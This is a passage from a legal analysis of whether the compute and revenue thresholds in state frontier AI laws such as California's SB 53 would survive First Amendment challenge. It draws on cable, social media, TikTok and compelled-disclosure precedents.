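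States defending a compute threshold could face the same difficulty. If larger models tend to be more dangerous, that is a reason to have a threshold, but it supports 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations equally. A state would need some evidence about what changes near the number it chose.

The court was more critical of the other limit, which stopped operators from filling more than 40% of their channels with affiliated programming. It said the FCC seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". The FCC had not explained why 50% would be too high or 30% too low. The court did not require proof that 40% was better than 39% or 41%, which no agency could provide. For California, the equivalent task would be to explain why the revenue threshold is $500 million rather than $100 million, the figure in the first committee proposal, or $1 billion.

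A legislature should find it easier to defend its choices than the FCC did. Administrative law requires an agency to explain its choices, but under *Turner* Congress need not compile that kind of record. A state legislature would ask for similar latitude. New York's regulator would be closer to the FCC's position if it added its own publication duties.

The 2001 decision also gives states some support for using imperfect measures. Time Warner and AT&T objected that a company's share of subscribers is not the same as its market power, because customers could switch to satellite television. The court held that the statute did not require the limit to apply only to companies with market power. But the FCC had to consider how subscriber share and market power were connected, and it had paid too little attention to satellite services, which were adding nearly three times as many subscribers a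 year as cable.

The FCC later adopted a 30% limit again. The D.C. Circuit (2009) still accepted the idea of a size limit and repeated that the statute's subscriber limit was not content-based. But it set the new rule aside as arbitrary, rejecting the 30% figure for the second time in nine years.

### A licence for size rules, or a ruling about cable?

On a broad reading, *Turner* lets a government regulate speakers according to any neutral trait, including size, if the law passes intermediate scrutiny. Support for this reading comes from Kennedy's statement that laws which burden speech without reference to the ideas expressed are content-neutral "in most instances". He did not rely on the bottleneck for that statement. The first *Time Warner* decision applied the same reasoning to a limit on subscribers. If courts accept the broad reading, both AI thresholds are probably neutral, and the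 dispute will be about the evidence.

On a narrow reading, Turner Broadcasting is about a cable operator's physical control of the wire. Justice Stevens wrote that an operator's control of essential facilities justified regulation that might be impermissible for other media. The Justice Department defended the subscriber limit on similar grounds, arguing that cable operators should not be compared to newspapers because no newspaper can block its rivals. In the 2001 decision, Judge Williams thought it would be odd if a government could break up a city's only daily newspaper in the name of diversity. An AI developer resembles a newspaper in that it cannot block its rivals. For example, OpenAI cannot stop a customer from opening a rival's chatbot, however large the company becomes.

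The narrow reading fits the facts of *Turner* better, but it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's later decision in *TikTok*. The special characteristic there was the risk of foreign data collection, which has nothing to do with a bottleneck. The most plausible position, between the two readings, is that a law singling out a few speakers needs a special characteristic to justify it, but that characteristic can be any relevant danger unrelated to their message. A state could argue that models trained with enormous amounts of compute pose such a danger.

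The revenue threshold is harder to defend this way, because a company's income does not make its model dangerous. The Cable Act's tiers partly answer this objection. Congress required less of cable systems with few channels, presumably because they had less room to give up, and a state could give a similar reason for requiring less of developers with little money. But the Court never had to decide whether that reason was good enough. The Cable Act also still required most small systems to carry some stations, while the AI laws do not require developers below the revenue threshold to publish anything about catastrophic risk.

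The special characteristic that justifies a speaker-based distinction can also disappear. Cable operators lost much of their hold over viewers as satellite and other services spread. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes a case in which the operator Cablevision asked the Supreme Court to overrule both *Turner* decisions. The Court has not done so, but a compute threshold could lose its justification in the same way if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with far less computing power.

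## How have courts treated size thresholds for online platforms?

Since 2021, several states have passed social media laws that cover only platforms above a certain size. Platform trade groups have objected that these laws single out certain speakers, an objection AI developers might also raise against the thresholds in frontier AI laws. In 2022, two federal appeals courts refused to apply strict scrutiny on that ground. The Supreme Court vacated both judgments in 2024 for other reasons, so the best surviving authority is its *TikTok* decision, which concerned a law that named a single company.

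### Florida's law on "big tech"

Florida's Senate Bill 7072, passed in 2021, limited the ways large platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. It covered any platform that had more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. A large frontier developer, by contrast, must pass both the compute and the revenue threshold. Florida's definition was so broad that it may have included Wikipedia and the craft marketplace Etsy.

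The law's backers openly targeted large Silicon Valley companies. Governor Ron DeSantis's signing statement quoted the bill's sponsor, who accused "big tech" oligarchs there of silencing conservatives. The law originally exempted any company that owned a theme park. Florida repealed that exemption after executives at Disney, which owns several theme parks, criticised another state law.

NetChoice, a trade association that represents companies such as Facebook and Google, was one of the law's challengers. Federal district judge Robert Hinkle blocked the law before it took effect. He found that its purpose was to defend conservative speech against supposed liberal bias, and held that this purpose alone subjected every provision to strict scrutiny. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that holding in *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida* (2022).

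The Eleventh Circuit would not use the politicians' statements against the law. It relied on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid ban on burning draft cards over what a few members of Congress had said about it. The Eleventh Circuit was more willing to consider Florida's formal findings, as the Supreme Court had done with Vermont's in *Sorrell*. But in those findings Florida complained only that platforms had treated users unfairly, which the court considered far less damning than Vermont's statement that drug marketers' messages conflicted with state goals.

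NetChoice also pointed out that the law covered only the largest platforms. The court acknowledged that the Supreme Court distrusts laws that burden some speakers and spare others, but it cited *Turner* and said Florida's thresholds might reflect a special characteristic of large platforms, such as their market power. In a footnote, it rejected NetChoice's claim that speaker-based laws always require strict scrutiny. It thought strict scrutiny was required only when the choice of speakers indicates discrimination by content or viewpoint, and it doubted that the speaker-based part of Vermont's law would have mattered by itself.

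The Eleventh Circuit wrote that Florida's size thresholds might have been aimed at a viewpoint or might have had a neutral explanation, and it did not find that market power was the state's real reason. Because precedent did not clearly allow judges to settle the question from legislators' remarks, the court held that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win on this point. It left open whether courts could ever consider such remarks.

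If a court took the same approach to an AI law, the state could avoid strict scrutiny early in the case just by giving a plausible neutral reason for the law's thresholds. California's SB 53 should pass that test easily, because nothing in its known history is as hostile to the companies it covers as DeSantis's signing statement.

### Why Florida still lost most of its law

The Eleventh Circuit then reviewed each provision and kept most of them blocked. Some were plainly content-based, such as a ban on removing a news organisation's posts because of their content. Others were content-neutral, such as a ban on removing political candidates from a platform. The court thought none of the limits on moderation would survive even intermediate scrutiny.

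At this stage, the platforms' size did not help Florida. The court found it hard to imagine a substantial interest in forcing large platforms, and only large ones, to carry candidates' and journalists' posts. Unlike the local stations in *Turner*, candidates and large news organisations had other ways to reach the public, including their own websites, email and television. The court also rejected the idea that a company loses its speech rights when it "hits it big". So even if market power explained why Florida singled out large platforms, it did not justify the obligations Florida imposed on them. A state that persuades a court that its AI thresholds are neutral could still lose if it cannot justify the obligations it imposes on the companies they cover.

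Florida's law also used size to decide whom it protected. Its definition of a "journalistic enterprise" included any company that put 100 hours of video online and had at least 100 million viewers a year. An outside brief pointed out that the pornography site PornHub met this definition, so YouTube Kids could not have removed soft-core videos that PornHub posted there or put an age check in front of them. The court called this the opposite of narrow tailoring. A neutral size threshold can still cover companies unrelated to the law's purpose.

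Florida did better with its disclosure requirements. The court applied *Zauderer* review and let the state require platforms to publish their moderation standards and tell users about rule changes. But it continued to block a requirement that platforms give a thorough written explanation for every post they removed. YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. Users could claim up to $100,000 per violation, so 10,000 inadequate explanations could cost a platform $1 billion.

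In that instance, the duty was more burdensome for large platforms. The AI laws mostly avoid this problem because a developer publishes one framework and a report for each new model, no matter how many customers it has.

### Texas's line at 50 million users

Texas's House Bill 20, also passed in 2021, barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law that December and treated the threshold as evidence against the state. A state senator had proposed lowering it to 25 million so that the law would cover sites like Parler and Gab, which were popular with conservatives, but the proposal failed. Pitman thought its failure suggested that legislators had meant to cover only platforms they considered biased against conservatives.

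A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision in *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022). Judge Andrew Oldham reasoned mainly that platforms do not speak when they remove other people's posts, so the law did not restrict their speech. He added that the law would survive even if the First Amendment applied, because it was content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny.

Oldham applied *Turner* to the size threshold and accepted that Texas could reasonably treat the largest platforms as a special problem. He cited their market dominance and network effects, meaning that a platform becomes more useful to its users as more people join. If everyone a person wants to reach is on one platform, a smaller rival is a poor substitute even if it is free and works just as well.

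A state has a reason to regulate platforms by number of users, because that number produces network effects. The AI laws use compute and revenue thresholds instead, and neither measure is as closely connected to the problem. Having millions of other users also does not make a chatbot much more useful to any one customer.

### What *Moody* left of the two rulings

The Supreme Court reviewed both cases in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and vacated both judgments because neither appeals court had considered the full range of services and activities that the laws covered. The Court did not rule on either size threshold. A vacated judgment binds no one, although later judges may adopt its reasoning.

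The Florida opinion has more persuasive force than the Texas one. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority in *Moody* that the Fifth Circuit had misunderstood the First Amendment, because a platform that selects and arranges posts for a feed is engaged in expression. She added that Texas could not restrict that expression to correct the balance of views online. Oldham had relied heavily on that aim to justify singling out large platforms, because he thought their dominance let them limit what people could say and hear. The Eleventh Circuit, by contrast, has since described *Moody* as largely agreeing with its own analysis, in a passage that Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes. That agreement was about whether moderation is speech and did not extend to what the court had said about size.

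The Florida case is still unresolved. According to Techdirt's *sb 7072* page, Judge Hinkle refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, although he thought the law was "literally impossible" to obey. The trial could produce evidence that the appeals court lacked in 2022 about why Florida chose its thresholds.

### TikTok: a law that named one company

The TikTok law, which Congress passed in 2024, covered TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, by name. It also let the president add other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if they threatened national security and the company behind them had more than a million monthly users. The president could not use this power on companies whose apps existed mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel.

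TikTok argued that the law's exclusion for reviews made it content-based. The Supreme Court did not decide that question, because Congress had covered TikTok by name and the exclusion did not affect that coverage. The Court therefore had no reason to consider the million-user threshold either, so *TikTok* is a ruling on a law that singles out a speaker, but not on a size threshold.

The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but did not decide the question, because the law regulated who owned the app, not what appeared on it, and was aimed at a hostile foreign government. The law's effect on speech was also indirect, since TikTok could have continued under a new owner. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that she would have held that the First Amendment applied.

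The government gave two reasons for the law. China might use TikTok to collect Americans' data, and it might secretly change which videos the app recommended. The first reason has nothing to do with what the videos say, but the second arguably does, and TikTok argued that it tainted the whole law. The Court disagreed, finding that the concern about data was enough to justify the law and that nothing in the record suggested Congress would have rejected the law without the concern about recommendations. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral.

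*TikTok*'s treatment of mixed motives would help a state defend an AI law. If one legislator supported a revenue threshold to spare start-ups the expense of compliance, and another supported it because she disliked large developers' advertisements, the state could argue that the legislature would have chosen the threshold for the first reason alone.

The Court cited TikTok's scale, its exposure to foreign control and the amount of sensitive data it held to explain why Congress could treat the app differently. Scale helped the government's case because it affected how much harm foreign control could do. An app with 500 users would have given China little data, and an equally popular app with no foreign owner would not have given China the same access. A similar connection between scale and danger could support the compute threshold. It could support the revenue threshold only if richer companies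 also put their models in front of more people, and the AI laws do not rely on that reason.

The Court kept its holding in *TikTok* narrow, noting that many companies collect data and that this alone would not justify treating one of them differently. The justices had also decided the case in a week, just before the law took effect, and warned that courts should be careful with new technology. A state can cite *TikTok* for its method of asking what justifies a distinction between speakers, but the state will have to supply its own justification and evidence.

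### A threshold based on children's use

Florida's House Bill 3, the law on children and addictive platforms from the *Uthmeier* case, has a more precise threshold. Passed in 2024, it bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A platform must meet four conditions before the law covers it:

- Users can upload material or see what other users post.
- At least 10% of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day or more on it.
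- It uses algorithms that analyse users' data to choose what they see.
- It has at least one feature that the state considers addictive, such as infinite scrolling or videos that play automatically.

The second condition depends on how heavily users under 16 use a platform, regardless of the platform's size. A forum with 200 daily users under 16 would meet it if 25 of them (12.5%) spent two hours a day there, but a network with 5 million such users would not if only 400,000 of them (8%) stayed that long.

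The trial judge had criticised the threshold as a moving target because it relies on data from the previous 12 months. The Eleventh Circuit saw this as an advantage in its November 2025 order, which let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. A platform that loses its young audience is no longer covered, so the law applies only to platforms that are currently a concern. The AI revenue threshold works similarly because it uses the previous year's figures. The compute threshold does not adjust by itself, so a model that took 10^26 operations to train will still be above it when much better models exist.

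The court also left the exact number to the legislature, saying that choosing two hours a day over one, three or six was a policy decision. The D.C. Circuit was much stricter when it rejected the cable limits in 2001, but an agency had set those limits and had to explain its figures. California could use the Florida order to defend its $500 million revenue threshold against a challenger who asks why it did not choose $400 million. The order would help less in defending the use of revenue at all, because hours of use are direct evidence of the compulsive use that Florida wanted to prevent, while revenue is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

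Florida also argued that the law did not burden speech, because platforms could avoid it by dropping the addictive features. The court rejected this argument, holding that deciding who may have an account affects who may speak, even if the platform's own choices bring it within the law. This ruling suggests that a state could not escape First Amendment review of an AI law merely by pointing out that developers choose to train very large models.

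### Is a gap in coverage a sign of bias?

The two judges in the majority classed the absence of Disney+ and Hulu as underinclusiveness. They quoted an earlier decision of their court, which said that intermediate scrutiny is meant to catch laws that restrict too much speech, not too little.

The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) had also argued, in a brief for a group of states and the District of Columbia, that HB 3 drew no inappropriate distinction between speakers. In a similar brief for a case about a Georgia law, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) argued that exceptions based on a site's function or users are not automatically speaker-based or content-based.

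Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. Streaming services had many of the same features as the covered platforms but no public conversation among users, and she thought their exclusion showed that the law was really about this "social" speech. She cited the warning in *Citizens United* about restrictions based on a speaker's identity. In her view, Florida had described a topic by its function, which had the same effect as naming it.

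That argument would be hard to make about an AI threshold. Rosenbaum could identify a feature of speech that the covered platforms shared and the exempt ones lacked, but developers above and below 10^26 operations make the same kinds of products and publish the same kinds of documents.

Her second argument is more useful to an AI developer. She wrote that even if the law was neutral, it did not do enough for its stated purpose. Children without accounts could still scroll endlessly or watch videos that played automatically, and 14-year-olds could use every addictive feature with a parent's permission. She called this a separate defect from underinclusiveness, because a law must advance the state's interest to survive intermediate scrutiny. The majority replied that platforms use account data to make these features more effective.

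A challenger could frame the exemption for Birch, the low-revenue developer in the earlier example, the same way. If Birch can release an equally dangerous model without publishing a framework, the challenger could argue that the law fails to advance safety, not merely that it leaves someone out. The state would answer, as Florida did, that partial coverage still reduces the danger.

### The rulings of 2026

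In October 2026, an Eleventh Circuit panel ruled 3–0 for Florida on the full appeal and overturned the injunction, finding that the law was probably content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny (Free Speech Center, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, 2026). The court noted that the law applied only to platforms that children had been found to use heavily and that combined algorithms with addictive features. The case now returns to the trial court in Tallahassee.

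The panel also remarked that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). A court could similarly check whether the developers above an AI law's threshold disagree about politics and regulation. If they do, the threshold is a poor tool for suppressing either side. This check would be less convincing with five companies than with 50, because a small group is more likely to share an outlook by chance.

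Courts in other states have been less favourable to laws on children's use of social media. By November 2025, district judges in Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Utah, California, Arkansas and Georgia had found such laws content-based. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished HB 3 from them partly because HB 3 had no exemptions for particular kinds of content, such as news, sports or entertainment. A state can therefore lose its claim to neutrality because of an exemption in the same definition as a size threshold, but these rulings do not establish that the threshold itself is suspect. A judge could give more attention to New York's exemption for academic AI research at universities in the state than to its revenue threshold.

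Georgia's law has since survived its first appeal. Reason reports that the Eleventh Circuit ruled in October 2026 that NetChoice had not provided enough evidence about the full range of sites the law covered. The decision did not rest on a finding that the law was neutral.

### How far the pattern extends to AI laws

The table sets out the four laws on which appeals courts or the Supreme Court considered who was covered.

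| Law | Whom it covered | Reason the court accepted or thought possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's SB 7072 | Platforms with more than $100 million in revenue or at least 100 million users | Market power | Most of the law stayed blocked; judgment later vacated |
| Texas's HB 20 | Platforms with more than 50 million US users | Market dominance and network effects | Upheld; judgment later vacated |
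| Federal TikTok law | TikTok, by name | Foreign control, scale and sensitive data | Upheld |
| Florida's HB 3 | Platforms that children use heavily and that have addictive features | Risk of addiction | Injunction overturned; case continues |

In each case, the court looked for a trait other than their opinions that the covered companies shared. When it found one, or thought one possible, it did not apply strict scrutiny to the law as a whole. Hinkle and Pitman, the trial judges who saw a size threshold as a warning sign, both had evidence that politicians disliked how the covered platforms handled speech. Without such evidence, a challenge to an AI threshold based only on the number or size of the companies it covers would probably not trigger strict scrutiny.

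This prediction is less certain for the states that have passed AI laws. California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second and Illinois in the Seventh, and rulings from the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits do not bind courts there. Only *TikTok* binds them, and it depended on a foreign threat that most American AI developers do not pose. A judge there could also give more weight to legislators' motives than the Eleventh Circuit did in 2022.

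The courts in the platform cases also said little about revenue thresholds. Florida's SB 7072 is the only law in the table that has one, and the Eleventh Circuit discussed it together with the user threshold as a possible sign of market power. No state has justified its AI revenue threshold as a sign of market power; the usual reason is the cost of compliance for small companies.

Finally, most of these disputes were about what platforms could remove or whom they could admit, whereas the AI laws make developers write about their own products. The closest precedent is the part of the 2022 Florida ruling that let the state require large platforms to publish their moderation standards. Those standards describe rules a platform already applies to its users, while a developer must also explain in its safety framework how it judges the risk of a catastrophe.

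## Does the threshold matter when the duty is to publish information?

Most of the heaviest duties in the frontier AI laws require a company to publish something. When businesses challenge such duties, courts usually choose the legal test based on what the business must say, such as a fact about its own products or an opinion on a disputed subject. Since 2019, federal appeals courts have reviewed several disclosure laws that applied only to companies above a certain size, and the size threshold had little effect on the results. A challenger's best authority for arguing that it still matters whom a law covers is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court criticised California for requiring a notice from an oddly narrow group of clinics.

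### Two notices for pregnancy clinics

California's law applied to centres that serve pregnant women, many of them run by Christian groups opposed to abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no medical licence and no licensed provider on site. The Court held by five votes to four that both required notices were probably unconstitutional.

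The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* review to the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but the law left out most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which treat millions of patients a year. The Court called the law "wildly underinclusive" and said that such a gap raises doubts about whether a government is really pursuing its stated aim.

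The unlicensed centres' notice is closer to an AI disclosure, because it stated a plain fact about the centre's own business. The Court found two defects in the notice even if *Zauderer* applied. California had no evidence that women mistook these centres for licensed clinics, so the harm was hypothetical. The notice was also unduly burdensome, because centres had to use the state's exact words in their advertisements and on their premises, in as many as 13 languages. A "Choose Life" billboard would have needed a 29-word government statement around it.

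Part of the second defect was the law's choice of who had to post the notice. A centre that offered pregnancy tests had to post it, but a business across the street that offered non-prescription contraceptives did not, even though a customer could just as easily mistake that business for a licensed clinic. Justice Thomas wrote that the law covered a "curiously narrow subset of speakers" and repeated the warnings about speaker-based laws from *Citizens United* and *Sorrell*.

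Alder, the large frontier developer in the earlier example, could make the same comparison with Birch, its equally capable but poorer rival. *NIFLA* suggests that exempting Birch can count against a state even under the most lenient test.

But coverage was only one of several problems with the unlicensed notice, and the Court never said it would have been enough alone. California also wrote the notice itself, whereas AI developers write their own documents. The centres also shared a view on abortion, and Justice Kennedy, in a concurrence that three other justices joined, thought the law's design suggested that California was discriminating against it. Justice Breyer, dissenting for four justices, saw no convincing evidence of that and pointed out that California required similar disclosures from other kinds of business.

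*NIFLA* also helps the states in some respects. The Court said that it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It also accepted that a potentially real harm, though not a purely hypothetical one, could be enough to justify a disclosure requirement. A state therefore doesn't have to wait for an AI catastrophe before requiring disclosure, as long as it has evidence that one is possible.

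### A threshold of 100,000 visitors

After Russia tried to influence the 2016 presidential election, Maryland passed a law on online political advertisements. It covered any website that accepted them and had at least 100,000 American visitors a month for most of the past year. Within 48 hours of a sale, the site had to publish who bought the advertisement, who controlled the buyer and how much the buyer paid. It also had to keep further records for state inspectors. The *Washington Post*, the *Baltimore Sun* and several other newspapers sued.

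The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the newspapers that challenged a Maryland law on online political advertisements in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). It found that the law was content-based because it singled out political speech, and that it compelled publishers to speak. The law also gave sites a reason to stop selling political advertisements, which earn them little, and Google had already stopped selling them in Maryland. The court didn't choose between strict scrutiny and the exacting scrutiny that the Supreme Court used for the disclosure rules in *Citizens United*. It thought the law would fail either test, partly because Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and on social media rather than newspaper sites.

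The visitor threshold was not one of the court's reasons for distrusting the law. The newspapers complained that Maryland had covered too many sites, not that it had unfairly spared small ones. A higher threshold might have helped the state. The Honest Ads Act, a bill in Congress, would have applied only to sites with at least 50 million monthly visitors, which few newspapers reach. A size threshold can therefore strengthen a disclosure law by exempting speakers who have nothing to do with the problem.

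### A revenue exemption for social media companies

California's Assembly Bill 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies to send the state reports on their content moderation twice a year, and the state would publish them. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue were exempt. X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), challenged the law.

A company had to report how its terms of service defined and dealt with categories of content that the state had chosen. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* lists them: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. The company also had to give statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category.

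The trial court had allowed the law under *Zauderer* review. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ruled that requiring them was probably unconstitutional. The judges thought a company could not fill in such a report without revealing its opinion on what counts as racism or misinformation. But Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges suggested a state could make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

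The $100 million exemption played no part in this reasoning. If California had repealed it, more companies would have had to write the reports, and the reports would have been just as objectionable.

The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law on children's privacy. The law covered businesses above certain thresholds, one of which was $25 million in annual revenue. It required them to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce it. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports required companies to give an opinion on what is harmful, even though companies sent them only to the state and only on request. SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from models used internally could therefore also count as compelled speech.

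### Two climate laws with revenue thresholds

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on November 9, 2026, is the best guide to how federal courts in California might treat SB 53. The case concerned two 2023 California laws. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 applies to those with more than $500 million, the same revenue threshold as in the AI laws. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

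SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three groups. For a frozen-food company, Scope 1 would include emissions from the fuel its own trucks burn, and Scope 2 would include emissions from generating the electricity for its freezers. Scope 3 would include emissions from its suppliers' farms and its customers' kitchens. SB 261 would require the same company to publish a report every two years on how climate change might harm its business and what it is doing in response.

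Judge Otis Wright, the trial judge, had treated all of this as commercial speech and refused to block either law. A divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him only in part:

| Required disclosure | Revenue threshold | Test | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | $1 billion | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably constitutional |
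| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | $1 billion | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk reports (SB 261) | $500 million | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

In the first two rows, the threshold had little effect on which test the court chose. SB 253 applied to the same companies in both, but the court used intermediate scrutiny for one part of their reports and strict scrutiny for the other.

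Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that the Scope 1 and 2 reports were commercial speech because they gave investors facts that mattered to them about a company's own operations. She compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets". WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) also quotes her as saying that no company had to accept blame, treat its emissions as a moral matter or endorse the state's climate policies. The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the reporting requirement passed the harder test. The court relied partly on studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments required such reports.

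Scope 3 reports failed because they cover other people's emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), companies would have had to collect the figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. California could have encouraged voluntary reports or made its own estimates.

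SB 261 failed because it would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and then say how climate change should affect their plans. The court called this "a speculative and contested policy question". It thought California could have offered companies incentives to report voluntarily, or regulated emissions directly.

Neither law firm mentions the revenue thresholds as a reason for any of the court's rulings. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued first that the laws compel noncommercial speech. The challengers also objected that the laws applied too broadly, and said California should have required reports only from publicly traded companies. WilmerHale reports that the court rejected this argument for Scopes 1 and 2.

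A state cannot treat this as approval of the $500 million figure in the AI laws. The climate laws covered thousands of companies in every industry, so their challengers could not compare them to a tax on 11 newspaper publishers. A developer challenging an AI law that covers five to ten companies could make that comparison.

The ruling is also provisional, because the court decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues. The trial court must decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 provision. If it can't, the law's other emissions reporting requirements may be blocked too. Because the panel was split, WilmerHale expects at least one side to ask for further review.

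### A training-data law with no size threshold

Assembly Bill 2013, the California training-data law that xAI challenged, is a useful comparison because it requires AI disclosure without a size threshold. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics that a developer's summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law covers individuals and free products, but it exempts some systems based on what they do, such as those for national defence.

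The duty can be light in practice. OpenAI's summary describes the data for all its systems in a few broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

The California law that xAI asked a federal court to block also covers xAI's smaller rivals, so xAI could not object that they were exempt. It argued instead that the law compels it to speak about how it builds its model, Grok, and should face strict scrutiny. It also argued that the law is vague and would take its trade secrets, since even a partial account of its sources could help competitors.

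Judge Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. He applied the Ninth Circuit's position that strict scrutiny applies to a compelled public disclosure unless the disclosure is commercial speech. He found that this disclosure was probably commercial speech because it helps people compare AI models on the market. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law was really an attempt to root out bias in training data. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judge answered that the cited passage came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute did not require anyone to discuss bias.

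Judge Bernal seemed inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too different from *Zauderer*, which concerned misleading advertising, to use that test. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found it too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer that challenges SB 53 will probably need to show in detail how the documents burden it or what they reveal.

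xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal ends.

Supporters of the law want the appeals court to apply a less demanding test than Judge Bernal did. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing for relaxed review of laws that promote the circulation of accurate information about commercial products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the argument, which is based on the public's dependence on a few large companies for information about AI. Transformer's *The lawsuit that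 could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a ruling for xAI could undermine every such law. The effect would depend on the court's reasoning. If the judges decided that even a list of data sources is not commercial speech, requirements to publish a safety framework would be at serious legal risk. If xAI won only because the 12 topics were too vague or exposed trade secrets, SB 53 would be at less risk, since it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

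### Which of SB 53's publications look like facts?

SB 53 requires four kinds of publication. No court has ruled on any of them, so the tests in the table are predictions based on the cases above.

| Publication | Who must publish it | Closest comparison | Likely test in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Scope 1 and 2 emissions; training-data summaries | Intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* |
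| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Existing moderation policies | Intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny is possible for some parts |
| Justification for a material change to the framework | Large frontier developers | No close match | Uncertain |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Climate-risk reports; reports on risks to children | Strict scrutiny, unless the court sees them as test results |

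The basic report should survive a First Amendment challenge. A model's release date and languages are facts about a product that a customer might want to know before buying. The report also covers the model's intended uses, but the developer decides what those are.

The safety framework is harder to classify. The developer must describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects, and much of that description is factual, such as whether it hires outside evaluators. The state can compare this to the moderation policies that the judges in *X Corp.* thought a company could be required to disclose, and to the moderation standards that the Eleventh Circuit let Florida require companies to disclose in 2022. It can also argue that a framework, like a Scope 1 report, does not force anyone to endorse a policy. A developer that thinks AI catastrophes are far-fetched could probably say so in its framework,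 provided it explained how it checks.

A challenger would answer that California chose the subject. In *X Corp.*, the state lost partly because companies had to describe their rules in the state's categories. SB 53 likewise defines catastrophic risk and requires developers to explain when they would consider a model capable of causing it. That explanation is closer to a judgement than the parts of the framework on cybersecurity or outside evaluators. The comparison with existing policies is also weaker for new developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, but a new developer might write one only because the law requires it.

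The state would also have to show that a safety framework is commercial speech. In *Sanchez*, the emissions reports qualified because investors use them, and Judge Bernal relied on the fact that customers compare models. Customers and investors might read a safety framework for the same reasons. But California passed SB 53 mainly to protect the public from disasters, and most of the people a disaster might harm are neither customers nor investors. California could strengthen its case with evidence that business customers use the frameworks when they choose a model.

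The duty to justify changes to a framework is harder to defend for some changes than for others. A company that drops a safety test because a better one exists can say so in a sentence. But if it decides that a danger is smaller than it had thought, its reason is an opinion on a disputed subject, and the state requires the company to defend that opinion in public.

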